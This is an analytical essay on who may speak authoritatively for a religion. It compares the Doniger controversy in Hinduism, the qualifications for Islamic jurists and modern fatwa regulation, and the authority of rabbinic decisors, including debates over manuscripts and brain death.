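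Hinduism has no central office that could have authorized Batra to speak for all Hindus, and a priest or the head of a monastery could not have done so either. His group nevertheless claimed to speak for millions. Batra could say with authority that the book offended him, and like anyone else he could point out its errors, but he had no standing to declare that the Vedas are the canon for all Hindus or that other people's versions of the *Ramayana* are "stray distortions". His power over Penguin came from the penal code and publishers' fear of mobs, neither of which depends on knowledge of Hinduism.

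In 2000, the American Academy of Religion's journal published an issue called "Who Speaks for Hinduism?", in which scholars addressed the question of authority. One contributor, Vasudha Narayanan, herself a Hindu, argued in "Diglossic Hinduism: Liberation and Lentils" that university courses dwelt on texts about liberation and neglected food, festivals and much of what Hindus do at home. Her criticism resembles the campaigners' complaint that scholars ignore practising Hindus, but her remedy was to study more of Hindu life. Doniger answered that growing up in a tradition does not by itself produce the knowledge a scholar needs, and that a teacher's faith should not matter. She distinguished teaching religion, which a parent or priest may do, from teaching about it.

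When the Academy defended Doniger in 2014, it said that scholars must be free "to offer any interpretation". A member of the Hindu American Foundation replied that those words were the root of the problem with religious studies. Doniger thought he had misunderstood scholarship, because nobody can state facts about the past without interpreting them. The Academy was right that neither a government nor a litigant should decide which interpretations scholars may publish. But an interpretation that scholars have a right to publish can still be a bad one, and a critic can fairly ask for a correction, a hostile review or a better book, none of which requires section 295A.

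Recent American disputes have been milder. In 2025 Vasant Bhatt, a political science student at the University of Houston, complained to a dean that a course called "Lived Hindu Religion" presented Hinduism as a political tool of Hindu nationalists. Mint reported that the dean and the director of religious studies reviewed the complaint with the instructor, Aaron Michael Ullrey. The university then defended the course, saying that it used terms such as "fundamentalism" for analysis, not criticism. Ullrey said that he had "never declared anything to be the essence of Hinduism". If his lectures bear that out, it answers the charge that he reduced Hinduism to politics, but the syllabus and lectures would also have to be checked to see whether the course still spent most of its time on politics.

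Harvard's Department of South Asian Studies apologised for an image it had posted to advertise an elementary Sanskrit course. The Coalition of Hindus of North America, an advocacy group, had called the post "Hinduphobic". Eastern Eye's *Harvard University apologises for Sanskrit course image criticised as 'Hinduphobic'* names the artist as Anirudh Sainath, an Indian who had drawn on themes from the *Mahabharata*. The department regretted an "insensitive" image but admitted no error about Sanskrit or Hinduism. It could choose another picture without giving up academic freedom, since an advertisement is not a research finding. The artist's nationality makes it harder to blame the image on Western contempt, but it does not prove the critics wrong.

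The same coalition held a seminar at Rutgers University where professors took the practitioners' side. In the coalition's press release on PR Newswire, Hitesh Trivedi, the Hindu chaplain at Rutgers, said that non-Hindus now normally frame the conversation about Hinduism, which leads to systematic misrepresentation. Jeffery Long, who teaches Indian philosophy at Elizabethtown College, traced Hindu influences in Western culture, including in *Star Wars*. Lavanya Vemsani, a historian of Indian religions at Shawnee State University, argued that modern academic books and popular culture sexually objectify women of the Hindu epics, including Kunti.

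In his notice, Batra also objected to Doniger's account of Kunti. Doniger had written that the sun god raped Kunti despite her protests. Batra's lawyer answered that the child was a divine blessing and asked whether God had raped the Virgin Mary. A historian who also dislikes such readings can give a better answer by checking whether Kunti consents in the *Mahabharata*, and under what threat.

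## Who may give a ruling in Islam

*Speaking for Islam* (Krämer and Schmidtke, 2006) points out that Islam has no church and no ordained clergy. Many people claim to speak for it, and a claim has effect only if other Muslims accept it. For about a thousand years, Muslim jurists have therefore written lists of the qualifications a person needs to give a ruling. Hindus have no agreed list of qualifications for ruling on Hindu doctrine.

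### Muftis, judges and mujtahids

A mufti answers questions, while a judge, or *qadi*, decides disputes between parties. A *mujtahid* is a jurist skilled enough to practise *ijtihad*, or independent reasoning. Mufti and judge are jobs, and people have held each without being mujtahids.

*The Criterion for Distinguishing Legal Opinions from Judicial Rulings*, written by al-Qarafi in the thirteenth century, distinguishes a judge's decision, which is final, from a mufti's opinion (fatwa), which is advisory. According to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Declaration 153* (2006), a fatwa is not binding in court but is binding in religion, and a Muslim may not go against it when there are clear proofs that it is correct. Laypeople can seldom assess these proofs, so in practice they have to rely on their judgment of the mufti.

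*Between Qadis and Muftis* (Fernandes, 2002) describes how judges and muftis worked under the Mamluk sultans of Egypt and Syria. A judge had to decide on the testimony in front of him. If he found no precedent and did not consider himself a mujtahid, he had to ask a mufti. Muftis could draw on a wider range of arguments, which is why rulers went to them for religious justification. In 1400, with Timur's army approaching Syria, a council met to consider whether the government could seize a third or a half of the merchants' capital to pay for troops. The judge Jamal al-Din al-Malati answered that the rulers had the power to do it on their own decision, but that no jurist could lawfully issue a fatwa for it. He had a reputation for leniency, and people often accused him of permitting hashish and looking for loopholes in the ban on riba.

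Most Muslims are not jurists, and their duty is *taqlid*, following someone who is. Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani of Najaf, Iraq, the best-known living Shia jurist, explains the duty in *Islamic Laws*, his manual for followers. Anyone who is not a mujtahid must either follow one or take the most cautious course, for example by avoiding an act that some mujtahids forbid and others allow. Sistani exempts the fundamentals of belief, which Muslims may not accept merely because an expert says so.

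Sunni jurists impose a similar duty but usually leave a layperson freer to choose whom to ask. IslamQA's *Adhering to One Madhab* explains that people in the early centuries heard few conflicting answers because they normally asked the mujtahids of their own town, who reasoned in broadly similar ways. A saver in Cairo can now find opposing rulings on bank interest on his phone.

### Al-Ghazali's list

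In *Al-Ghazālī on the Essentials of Interpretative Autonomy (Ijtihād)*, al-Ghazālī defines complete ijtihad as searching until one feels there is nothing left to find. He notes that Arabic speakers used the verb for carrying a millstone but never for carrying a mustard seed.

Al-Ghazali holds that a mujtahid needs eight kinds of knowledge. Four concern the sources: the Qur'an, the reports about the Prophet, the consensus of scholars, and reason. He uses "reason" to mean the presumption that people have no obligation until a text, or an analogy with a text, shows that they do. The mujtahid must also know the rules of proof and enough Arabic to follow the texts. He has to check that no later text has repealed the one he is using, and that trustworthy people transmitted the reports he relies on.

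Al-Ghazali relaxes nearly every requirement for a jurist. The jurist does not have to know grammar as well as the great grammarians, and he may trust the two most respected collections of reports about the Prophet without investigating every transmitter. He can also do without formal theology, because the Prophet's companions had none. He does not have to answer every question either. Malik, the founder of one of the Sunni schools of law, was once asked forty questions and answered "I don't know" to thirty-six of them.

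Hallaq condenses al-Ghazali's list to seven requirements and uses it to argue that the gate of ijtihad had stayed open. One requirement is knowing the substance of the manuals of detailed legal rules, with an exception for jurists who cannot manage it. But al-Ghazali says these details are not essential, since mujtahids produced them, though he adds that people in his day acquired the skill of ijtihad by studying them. Hallaq's summary makes the standard look slightly higher than al-Ghazali set it, which works against Hallaq's own argument.

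Al-Ghazali set two further conditions, which concern faith and character rather than skill. The mufti must be a Muslim, so a Catholic professor could not qualify, however learned. The mufti must also be upright for other people to rely on his fatwa. A jurist of bad character can still reason correctly about the law and act on his own conclusion, but others may not rely on it.

Al-Ghazali used a famous inheritance problem to illustrate his exception for jurists who rule on a single subject. A woman dies leaving a husband, a mother, full brothers and sisters, and half-siblings on her mother's side. The Qur'an's fixed shares give half to the husband, a sixth to the mother and a third to the half-siblings, which uses up the estate. Full siblings inherit only what remains, so they get nothing. According to his translator, the caliph Umar ruled that way, but the same situation came before him two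 years later. This time the full siblings argued that even if their father had been a donkey, they would still have the same mother as the half-siblings, and Umar let them share.

Umar reached his first ruling by arithmetic, but the second required a judgement about why the half-siblings inherited at all. The Prophet's companions disagreed about which ruling was correct. Al-Ghazali held that a specialist in inheritance could rule on this question even if he did not know the reports about wine. A mujtahid who erred on it would not sin, because no decisive text settles it. Ijtihad is not allowed on matters that decisive proofs settle, such as the duty to pray five times a day. Modern disputes are often about which matters are settled in this way.

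### Licences and the most learned jurist

Al-Ghazali did not say who should check whether a jurist met the conditions he set. Under the Mamluks, other jurists did this by issuing licences. The scholar al-Qalqashandi's teacher in Alexandria gave him a licence, signed by several scholars, to teach and to give fatwas according to the school of al-Shafi'i. People presumably thought a man more reliable if he had more licences.

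Other jurists could also take a licence away. In the late 1350s a council forbade Ibn al-Naqqash to give fatwas after rivals accused him of departing from his school's teaching, though his friendship with the sultan had protected him for a while. The system was open to corruption because muftis charged for their opinions, which made licences valuable. Fernandes mentions a respected jurist in Damascus whose colleagues denounced him for selling licences to unqualified people.

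Twelver Shia Muslims, the largest branch of Shia Islam, have a more visible hierarchy, headed by a few jurists who are each known as a *marja'*, or "reference to follow". The Middle East Institute's *Will Sistani Be the Last Legend?* describes the hierarchy as based on superior legal knowledge. A marja' must be a male Twelver of good character who is alive when the follower first chooses him. When the mujtahids differ on everyday matters, Sistani requires laypeople to follow the most learned one.

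In *A Code of Practice For Muslims in the West*, Sistani says that a layperson who cannot identify the most learned jurist must ask people with enough legal knowledge to do so. The testimony of two such experts is sufficient unless two others contradict it. A single expert is enough if the layperson trusts him, so the layperson still has to decide which experts to believe. If the experts cannot tell which of two candidates is more learned, the layperson should follow the more cautious one, and if both are equally cautious, he may generally choose either.

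Mervin (2017), in *Writing the History of Religious Authority in Najaf*, describes the hierarchy of marja's, the leading Shia jurists, as "floating" and always open to negotiation. She counts four of them in Najaf alone, so a marja' is not the kind of Shia pope that outsiders tend to picture. The institution took its modern form in the nineteenth century, when the telegraph helped Najaf answer questions from far away, and the word was not in ordinary use in its present sense until the 1950s. Insiders commonly believe the institution is older, and religious writers have compiled lists of marja's going back to the tenth century. The earlier scholars on these lists did exercise some kind of authority.

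In both branches, a jurist's authority therefore depends on recognition by other jurists and by followers. The main difference is that a Twelver normally commits to one jurist's rulings, whereas a Sunni can take his next question to a different mufti.

### The Amman Message and Egypt's law of 2025

After the invasion of Iraq, militants issued fatwas declaring other Muslims apostates and permitting their killing. King Abdullah II of Jordan asked 24 senior scholars who counts as a Muslim, whether anyone may declare a Muslim an apostate, and who may issue fatwas. Sistani and the head of al-Azhar were among those who replied. In July 2005 a conference of 200 scholars from 50 countries approved the resulting Amman Message.

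The third point of the Amman Message bars anyone from issuing a fatwa without the qualifications his own school of law requires, or without following the schools' method. Nobody may claim unlimited ijtihad or found a new school. The sponsors call this a unanimous consensus of the Muslim community. Sunni and Shia jurists did reach a remarkable agreement, but King Abdullah II of Jordan had invited established scholars, who could be expected to agree that only established methods count.

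The International Islamic Fiqh Academy supplied a common list of qualifications for muftis a year later, also in Amman. Its requirements go beyond al-Ghazali's. The mufti must know the schools' disagreements, the purposes of the law and the customs of the people he is advising, and he must consult specialists on subjects such as medicine and economics. The Academy wanted councils rather than single muftis to rule on difficult modern questions. An economist can advise such a council on how banks work but cannot issue the fatwa.

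Egypt went further in June 2025, when President Abdel Fattah El Sisi signed Law No. 86. According to MENA's *Sisi signs law regulating Islamic fatwas* (2025), only three bodies may now issue fatwas on public matters: al-Azhar's Council of Senior Scholars, the Islamic Research Academy (which approved fixed bank returns in 2002), and Dar al-Ifta (the office of Egypt's mufti). Some other al-Azhar and joint committees may answer private questions, as may qualified imams from the Ministry of Endowments.

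The head of Dar al-Ifta defended the law in The Egyptian Gazette by comparing it to the regulation of medicine. He blamed self-appointed preachers and social media influencers for confusion and, in many cases, incitement to violence. An untrained mufti can do great harm, as the comparison suggests, but a good mufti is harder to identify than a good surgeon, because fatwa councils have no equivalent to a medical board's check on whether patients survive.

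Critics worried about the bill's penalties of up to six months in prison and a fine of 100,000 Egyptian pounds (about 2,000 dollars). Coptic Solidarity reproduces objections by the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, including that nobody checks the Council of Senior Scholars when it settles disputes between the fatwa bodies. Al Manassa reported that Fawzy, who spoke for the bill, told parliament that the prison term would not apply to things people publish.

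The institutions were also competing with one another. Al-Azhar objected to the draft, and parliament accepted its amendments, so an al-Azhar representative must now head each of the ministry's fatwa committees. Al Manassa's *A quiet showdown over fatwa authority* (2025) describes this as a victory for al-Azhar in a long struggle. In 2017 a media council whose members Sisi had appointed tried to regulate fatwas, and al-Azhar saw Sisi's wider campaign to renew religious discourse as an intrusion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The law Sisi signed excludes jurists outside the approved bodies, however much Islamic law they know.

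An older argument for local control is that a mufti needs to know the people he is advising. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, used it against a declaration by the International Union of Muslim Scholars, which addresses Muslims everywhere. The point about local knowledge is a good one, and jurists were already making it in the eleventh century. But the local government usually decides who counts as the recognised local authority.

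### Reformers from the universities

Under most of these rules, a professor who reads the Qur'an in a new way may publish that reading but may not issue a ruling based on it. Fazlur Rahman tried to change what jurists did. He was the son of a traditionally trained scholar, took a doctorate at Oxford and taught at Wilfred Cantwell Smith's institute in Montreal. In the 1960s he directed a government institute of Islamic research in Pakistan, where President Ayub Khan wanted religious support for his reforms.

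Rahman later called his method a "double movement" and set it out in *Islam and Modernity* (1982). The interpreter first goes back to the situation that a Qur'anic verse addressed and works out what the verse was meant to achieve there. He draws general moral aims from many such verses. Then he returns to the present, studies it just as carefully, and asks what rule would serve those aims now.

Polygamy is one of Rahman's examples. The Qur'an lets a man marry up to four women, in a passage about the treatment of orphans, but tells him to marry only one if he fears he cannot be fair. A later verse says that men will never be able to treat their wives equally. Rahman concluded that the Qur'an had limited an existing custom for the time being, with monogamy as the goal. Most jurists read the later verse as referring to affection, which nobody can divide equally, and held that fairness in housing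 and money was enough.

The weak step is the move from verses to aims, because two careful readers can find different aims in the same verses. Jurists also reason about the purposes of the law, but they do not normally let a purpose override an explicit permission. Rahman's opponents in Pakistan concentrated instead on a passage in his book *Islam* (1966) where he called the Qur'an entirely the word of God and, in an ordinary sense, also entirely the word of Muhammad. Religious parties, which also wanted to weaken Ayub Khan, organised protests. Rahman resigned in 1968 and later taught at the University of Chicago.

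Nasr Hamid Abu Zayd, who taught Arabic at Cairo University, argued that the Qur'an came from God but addressed its first hearers in the language and ideas of their culture, and that scholars should therefore study it with the tools they use for other texts. When he applied for promotion in 1992, one assessor, Abd al-Sabur Shahin, a professor and prominent preacher, accused him of attacking the faith. Abu Zayd's supporters pointed out that Shahin had advised one of the Islamic investment companies Abu Zayd had criticised.

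A group of lawyers then sued to end Abu Zayd's marriage, arguing that a Muslim woman cannot be married to an apostate. A lower court dismissed the suit, but in June 1995 the Cairo Court of Appeal declared him an apostate and dissolved the marriage. He insisted throughout that he was a Muslim. He and his wife, Ibtihal Younis, moved to the Netherlands, and Egypt's Court of Cassation upheld the judgment in 1996.

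The court was deciding whether Nasr Abu Zayd was still a Muslim, which was a different question from the quality of his research, which the university had assessed. The appeal judges' binding authority over his marriage gave them no special competence in seventh-century Arabic, and their judgment does not show that he was wrong about it. The Amman Message forbids declaring a believer an apostate, but it makes an exception of anyone who denies a "necessarily self-evident tenet of religion", and the court had found that he denied several.

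Amina Wadud, an American convert and professor, applied an approach like Rahman's in *Qur'an and Woman* (1992). One verse makes men *qawwamun* over women (often translated as "in charge of"), partly because men spend their wealth on women's support. Wadud read this support as a condition, so that a man who provides nothing has no such standing, and she denied that the verse makes men superior by nature.

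She needed nobody's permission to publish that. But in March 2005 she led Friday prayers in New York for a congregation of men and women, which raised the legal question of whether the men had fulfilled their duty to pray. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian jurist with a large television audience, replied that the schools of law do not allow a woman to lead men in the Friday prayer. A historian could add that medieval writers name a few early jurists, including al-Tabari, who let women lead men in prayer. This is evidence against claiming that all Muslim jurists have agreed, but it does not settle whether the New York prayer counted for those who attended.

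### Abou El Fadl and the jurists' reply

Jurists usually reply that such reformers lack recognised training, so their methods produce opinions rather than law. This objection is harder to make against Khaled Abou El Fadl, who studied with jurists in Kuwait and Egypt, took a doctorate at Princeton and teaches law in Los Angeles.

In *Speaking in God's Name* (2001), Abou El Fadl examines fatwas about women by Saudi Arabia's official council of jurists, which had, for example, forbidden them to drive. He accepts that laypeople may defer to jurists, but only as they would to an agent who has worked to find out what God instructed. He sets five conditions for this deference: the jurist must be honest about what he found, search diligently, consider all the relevant evidence, interpret it reasonably, and show self-restraint by not passing off his own judgement as God's will.

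The Saudi jurists were fully trained by recognised standards. Abou El Fadl complained that they cited the reports that suited them and presented the result as God's command. Applying his conditions can reveal this fault, which checking for a licence cannot. But a layperson will rarely know whether a jurist has left out evidence, so other jurists have to check, and Abou El Fadl gives them no power to enforce their findings.

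The jurists are right that Wadud's reading binds no one, but their reply does not show that it is mistaken. Al-Ghazali required skills and accepted expertise in a single subject, and Abu Zayd had the skills in Arabic at least. The word "recognised" came later, with the licences, and a jurist who relies on it has to say whose recognition he means.

### The Open Letter and Haykel

In June 2014 the armed group Islamic State proclaimed its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, caliph of all Muslims. On 19 September more than 120 Muslim scholars answered him in an *Open Letter* (2014) addressed to "Dr. Ibrahim Awwad Al-Badri", his real name. He had a doctorate in Qur'anic studies, but the scholars evidently did not think that was enough to qualify him to give rulings.

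The 17-page letter condemns 24 of the group's acts, according to the Wilson Center's *Muslims Against ISIS Part 3*. The signatories first argue that a fatwa requires proper learning and must follow classical legal theory. They say it is forbidden to "cherry-pick" a verse without considering everything else the Qur'an and the reports about the Prophet teach on the matter. Their arguments are almost entirely Islamic, according to *Delegitimizing ISIS On Islamic Grounds*. In one note, which New Age Islam reproduces, they cite a weak chain of narrators as their reason for rejecting a report in which the Prophet says he was sent with the sword.

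Bernard Haykel, a Princeton specialist in Islamic law and politics, told the journalist Graeme Wood for "What ISIS Really Wants" (The Atlantic, early 2015) that the group's fighters drew on real Islamic texts. He said that in practising slavery, crucifixion and beheading they were "smack in the middle of the medieval tradition", and he was dismissive of the claim that the group had simply distorted Islam.

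On slavery, at least, Haykel had not contradicted the signatories, though many readers thought he had. Islamic State had enslaved women from the Yazidi religious minority in northern Iraq. The Rationalist Society of Australia's *Muslim Scholars Refute ISIS* quotes the signatories' charge that the group had "resuscitated" something that Islamic law had worked to undo, after a century of Muslim consensus against it. The word "resuscitated" implies that Muslims had once practiced slavery. Medieval jurists wrote detailed rules on it and let a man have sex with a woman he owned, which is the kind of fact Haykel had in mind. He was describing what jurists wrote and Muslims did, while the signatories were saying what a Muslim may do now.

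Each side also made claims that belonged to the other's field. The signatories wrote that Muslims had been united against slavery for over a century, but Saudi Arabia abolished it only in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981. This mistake does not invalidate their ruling, because a jurist could base it on today's consensus. Haykel told Wood that the fighters had "just as much legitimacy as anyone else". He was right if he meant that a historian cannot certify one group's Islam as the true one, but if he meant that the fighters' rulings were as sound in law as those of qualified jurists, historical evidence could not support him. He later said in an interview that the group's Muslim critics were fully within the tradition, and that nothing in Islam had made the group inevitable.

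Someone who reads the letter as history will think that no respected jurist ever permitted what Islamic State did. He will be unprepared when its propagandists quote medieval law books accurately, and he will not understand how they persuade recruits. Nine days before the letter appeared, President Obama said the group was "not Islamic". The jurists were more careful. Al-Azhar condemned the group that winter but declined to call its members unbelievers. Someone who reads Haykel as stating a norm makes a worse mistake. He will agree with Islamic State that a Muslim who rejects slavery is less faithful to Islam than one who practises it.

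They did disagree about whether the fighters were cherry-picking. Haykel denied it, and he was right that slavery is not an obscure part of medieval law. But medieval jurists were divided over how to treat people who, like the Yazidis, were neither Muslims, Christians nor Jews. Many in the Hanafi and Maliki schools would have let them keep their religion and live under Muslim rule if they paid a tax. Islamic State chose the harsher opinions, and a historian can show this from the same books without believing in the law they contain.

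## Rabbis who decide Jewish law and professors who study it

Jewish religious law, or *halakhah*, covers food, the Sabbath, marriage, business and medical care. A Jew who is unsure what it requires can ask a rabbi, and a rabbi who is unsure can write to a *posek* (plural *poskim*), a legal authority whose rulings other rabbis follow. The posek's written reply, which normally gives his sources and reasoning, is called a *responsum*.

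Ordination certifies that a rabbi has studied enough law to answer questions, but most ordained rabbis never become poskim. Someone becomes a posek because other people bring him hard questions and act on his answers.

Law books gain authority in a similar way. Joseph Caro, a sixteenth-century rabbi in Safed, wrote the standard code, the *Shulhan Arukh*, and Moses Isserles of Kraków added to it. Bleich (1993), in *The Role of Manuscripts in Halakhic Decision-Making*, cites an eighteenth-century rabbi, Jonathan Eibeschütz, who had received a tradition that the scholars of Caro's generation accepted the code as binding. According to another tradition, almost two hundred rabbis endorsed Caro's method of following the view shared by at least two of three great medieval authorities. A historian might doubt that number, but the code would still bind Orthodox Jews, who have lived by it for centuries.

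### Louis Jacobs and the Chief Rabbi

Louis Jacobs studied at yeshivas in Manchester and Gateshead and later at University College London, according to Posen Library's *Louis Jacobs*. In *We Have Reason to Believe* (1957), he accepted the main finding of modern biblical criticism, that the Pentateuch (the five books of Moses) combines the work of several authors from different periods. He did not think this made it any less God's word. He wrote that people can hear God's voice only "through the medium of human beings" (quoted in Akarinohon's *Louis Jacobs*).

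In 1961 Britain's Chief Rabbi, Israel Brodie, stopped Jacobs from becoming principal of Jews' College, a rabbinical seminary in London. In 1964 he refused the certificate Jacobs needed to return to his former pulpit at the New West End Synagogue. The synagogue's managers appointed Jacobs anyway. The building belonged to the United Synagogue, a federation of more than 80 congregations, which then voted 138 to 94 to remove the managers, as JTA's *Board Members of London Synagogue Removed in Dispute Over Rabbi* reported. Nearly half the congregation left and founded an independent synagogue with Jacobs as its rabbi.

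Brodie thought the authority of the law was at stake. Time's *The Jews of Britain* quotes him as saying that denying the Torah's "divine source and unity" was directly opposed to Orthodox teaching. A Jew has an obvious reason to keep commandments that God dictated, but he may wonder why he should keep ones that human editors put together. Jacobs kept the law himself and thought it still bound Jews. His supporters thought the issue was whether a rabbi could tell his congregation what the evidence had convinced him of, and some accused Brodie of defending fundamentalism.

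Norman Cohen argued in the Orthodox journal *Tradition* in 1966 that the real question was whether Jacobs would succeed Brodie as Chief Rabbi. Spears (1966), in *Letter to the Editor of Tradition about the Jacobs Affair*, objected that this treated the theology as marginal. Rivalry may explain why the quarrel became so bitter, but Jacobs and Brodie did disagree about who wrote the Pentateuch.

Brodie had the authority to decide who could serve in the United Synagogue's pulpits, and he reported the usual Orthodox position correctly. But withholding a certificate is not an argument about who wrote Deuteronomy, and Jacobs could be right about that without having shown that an Orthodox college ought to employ him.

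Historians of Jewish thought have since questioned whether Orthodoxy has a fixed creed. The medieval philosopher and jurist Maimonides drew up thirteen principles of faith, one of which is that the Torah comes from God. Shapiro (2021), in *Response to Criticism Part 4; Rabbi Zvi Yehuda and the Hazon Ish*, quotes Moses Sofer, a leading traditionalist of the early nineteenth century, who said that Maimonides was the first to devise such a list. Shapiro argues that some later authorities thought a Jew could deny some of the principles and remain within the community. This gives Jacobs only limited support, because Shapiro has no doubt that these authorities believed God gave the Torah.

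### Why the Hazon Ish distrusted new manuscripts

Avraham Karelitz (1878–1953), whom Jews usually call the Hazon Ish after the title of his books, moved from eastern Europe to Mandate Palestine in 1933 and helped make the town of Bnei Brak a centre of strict Orthodoxy. He held no official post but was one of the century's most influential poskim (rabbis who decide Jewish law). During his lifetime scholars were publishing medieval legal works that had gone unread in libraries. Some of these works contradicted settled rulings, and he refused to let them overturn those rulings.

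In Bleich's account, the Hazon Ish held that majority rule binds only when a court votes, so Caro may have knowingly followed a minority. Finding three more medieval rabbis who disagreed with Caro would therefore prove little. Even a scholar who wanted to follow the majority could not determine what it was, because many authorities never wrote down their opinions and many books are lost.

His other reasons concern the manuscripts themselves. Scholars had studied and corrected the familiar books for generations, but nobody had checked the new finds. The copyists of these manuscripts were often unknown, and sometimes the authors were too. The librarian Binyamin Richler, whom Bleich quotes, calculates that a scribe who copied 100,000 words with 99.5 per cent accuracy would still make 500 mistakes.

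The Hazon Ish also believed that God had watched over the text of the Talmud, the central work of rabbinic law. When a correspondent proposed correcting a passage from a manuscript in Munich, the Hazon Ish asked whether one scribe's slip had hidden the true meaning from every leading scholar since the Middle Ages, and answered, "I will have none of it." He added that earlier scholars might have known this same manuscript and rejected it in favor of the majority reading.

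A textual scholar would object to choosing a reading by counting manuscripts, because two copies of the same faulty original repeat its error, and one independent copy may be better evidence than both. Familiar texts can also preserve old mistakes, especially when later readers have found ways to explain them. Medieval authorities knew this. Maimonides examined Talmud manuscripts about five hundred years old and overruled the Geonim, the heads of the Babylonian academies, because their text was wrong. According to Reiner, in *Textual Variants and Textual Criticism in the Works of Rabbenu Tam*, the twelfth-century French Talmudist Rabbenu Tam identified sentences that students and copyists had added to the Talmud, and challenged their legal force.

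The Hazon Ish answered, in the case of Maimonides, that God had allowed different versions to survive only where scholars disputed the text, and that where they had all agreed, no other version was possible. This is a claim about the past, so manuscripts can provide evidence against it. His argument about Caro is much harder for a historian to refute, because it does not depend on the received text being accurate.

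A ruling on newly married couples shows how the law can remain in force despite such a mistake. Caro's code lets a husband lie on his bride's bed at a time when the law keeps them apart. In the nineteenth century the German rabbi Jacob Ettlinger compared the rule with responsa of the Geonim, published in 1858, and concluded that it rested on a misreading of one of them. He therefore rejected it, but few rabbis followed him. Ovadia Yosef, a later Chief Rabbi of Israel, pointed out that the medieval author who supposedly misread the responsum had also thought the rule reasonable in itself, so it could stand even if Ettlinger was right about the old text.

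Poskim can also misuse this freedom. Moshe Feinstein of New York, the most widely followed American posek of his time, held that non-Jews receive no heavenly reward for keeping Jewish commandments. When a correspondent showed him two earlier authorities who said otherwise, Feinstein replied that since the statements were wrong, ignorant students must have written them. He was entitled to reject the opinions, but his disagreement was poor evidence that the two authorities had not written them. Yechiel Weinberg, another eminent posek, took nearly the opposite attitude and called the study of newly found manuscripts "obligatory".

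The dispute divided people who were close to each other. Zvi Yehuda studied with the Hazon Ish almost daily for a time in the 1940s, then left the yeshiva world, went to university and eventually earned a doctorate. Shapiro identifies him as the recipient of fourteen of the Hazon Ish's letters, the last of them full of love and disappointment. Yehuda later reported that his teacher had said even Moses's Torah scroll would be invalid if it differed from the received text. Rabbi Manning's *Archeology Part 2* (2018) records that another academic, Shnayer Leiman, disputed this. According to Kotzk Blog (2016), the scholar B. M. Lewin, who had taught Yehuda and edited many volumes of the Geonim's writings, asked him in 1943 why the yeshivas ignored them.

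### Haym Soloveitchik on custom and books

For many Jews, newly found texts competed with family custom. In *Rupture and Reconstruction* (1994), the historian Haym Soloveitchik, who belongs to a famous rabbinic family, summed up a change in the American Orthodoxy he had grown up with as the "new and controlling role that texts now play". The older generation had learned the law mainly by imitation. A woman knew how much unleavened bread to eat at Passover because she had watched her parents, whereas her granddaughter looks up the minimum in a book.

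The shift gives more power to people who know the books. If the way a grandmother kept her kitchen conflicts with a printed rule, her granddaughter may now decide that she was mistaken. Many of the essay's readers linked the change to growing strictness and the rising influence of yeshiva heads. Soloveitchik protested that some of these readers had misunderstood him (The Jewish Press, 2022). Goldberg (2019), in *Responding to "Rupture and Reconstruction"*, thanked him for raising the subject but questioned his evidence and methods.

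A posek, unlike a historian, may treat custom as binding in itself. Bleich retells a story about one of Soloveitchik's ancestors, Joseph Baer Soloveitchik. A Hasidic leader said he could prove that he had rediscovered the blue dye the Bible prescribes for ritual fringes. Joseph Baer refused to approve the dye because nobody had handed down a tradition of using it, and quoted the verse "Ask your father, and he will tell you".

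### Is brain death death?

Neither custom nor old books dealt with a patient whose brain has stopped working while a ventilator keeps air moving through the lungs. His heart can keep beating for some time. If he is dead, surgeons may take the heart to save someone else, but if he is alive, removing it kills him. Koren Publishers explains that most donation of vital organs depends on whether such patients are dead, because organs deteriorate quickly without oxygen.

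The usual starting point is a passage of the Talmud about a building that collapses on the Sabbath. Rescuers may break the Sabbath to dig for someone who might be alive. When they reach a body, they must decide how much of it to uncover before giving up. One opinion is to uncover it as far as the nose, and another, in the standard text, as far as the heart. The Talmud adds that rescuers who start from the head need check only the nose, since Genesis refers to the breath of life in the nostrils.

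Some versions of the text have "navel" instead of "heart". Rescuers looking at the navel would presumably be watching the belly rise and fall, so both opinions would be about breathing. With "heart", one opinion seems to be about the heartbeat. A philologist may be able to show which word is older. But that would not settle whether the rabbis equated death with the end of breathing or just used breathing as the easiest sign of life to check, a distinction they had little reason to make before ventilators existed.

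Later sources leave a similar gap. The traditionalist Moses Sofer ruled that a person is dead if they lie as still as a stone, have no pulse and have stopped breathing. Opponents of brain death as a criterion stress the pulse in this ruling, while supporters stress the breathing. *Defining Death* (2013), a Conservative study on Rabbi Daniel Nevins's website, argues that Judaism has historically defined life and death by respiration.

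Doctors can say whether the brain stem, which drives breathing, has stopped working, whether it could recover, and how reliable their tests are. A rabbi who gets these facts wrong may misapply his own rule. But doctors cannot say whether halakhah counts a body with a beating heart and no capacity to breathe as a living person.

Israel's Chief Rabbinate permitted heart transplants in 1986, when the country's hospitals wanted to begin performing them. It accepted brain-stem death as death because the patient had permanently stopped breathing. It also required strict tests and wanted its own representative on the committee that would declare patients dead, apparently because it had more confidence in its legal ruling than in the doctors.

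The Chief Rabbinate relied partly on Moshe Feinstein, whose views are in dispute. In 1968 Feinstein called heart transplants a double murder, of the donor and of the recipient, who then usually died soon afterwards. In 1976 he wrote to his son-in-law, Moshe Tendler, a rabbi and professor of biology, about patients who could not breathe for themselves. He described a test that shows whether blood still reaches the brain, and compared a patient whose brain had lost its connection with the body to someone decapitated. Two years later he again forbade heart transplants.

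Tendler read the 1976 responsum as accepting brain death, and Feinstein's son Dovid supported that reading. They could attribute the bans to poor results and careless diagnosis. Others replied that the blood-flow test was an extra safeguard before declaring death and did not replace the older signs. They also argued that Feinstein would hardly have repeated the ban if he thought the donors were dead. What Feinstein meant is a historical question, and a scholar can compare the letters, their dates and the medicine of the time. The scholar should also give weight to what Feinstein's family remembered, though Tendler had a public position to defend as well. But even a conclusive answer would bind only those who regard Feinstein as their authority.

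The question came up again in the Rabbinical Council of America (RCA), the main body of Modern Orthodox rabbis in the United States. Marc Angel, its president from 1990 to 1992, had asked Tendler for a form on which members' congregants could name someone to make their medical decisions. Angel recalls in *Brain-Stem Death and Organ Donation* that Tendler concluded that brain-stem death was death in Jewish law and that donating organs was praiseworthy. Many people took this to be the RCA's policy.

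In 2010 a committee of seven rabbis from the Rabbinical Council of America (RCA) sent its thousand members a 110-page study that questioned the group's stand on brain death. Ain (2010) reported in *RCA Backs Off Stand on Brain Death for Transplants* that most of the legal scholars cited in the study required both breathing and heartbeat to stop before a person is considered dead, while a minority accepted brain death. This count helps outsiders learn what rabbis have written, but using it to decide the law is open to the Hazon Ish's objection that published opinions are not votes in a court.

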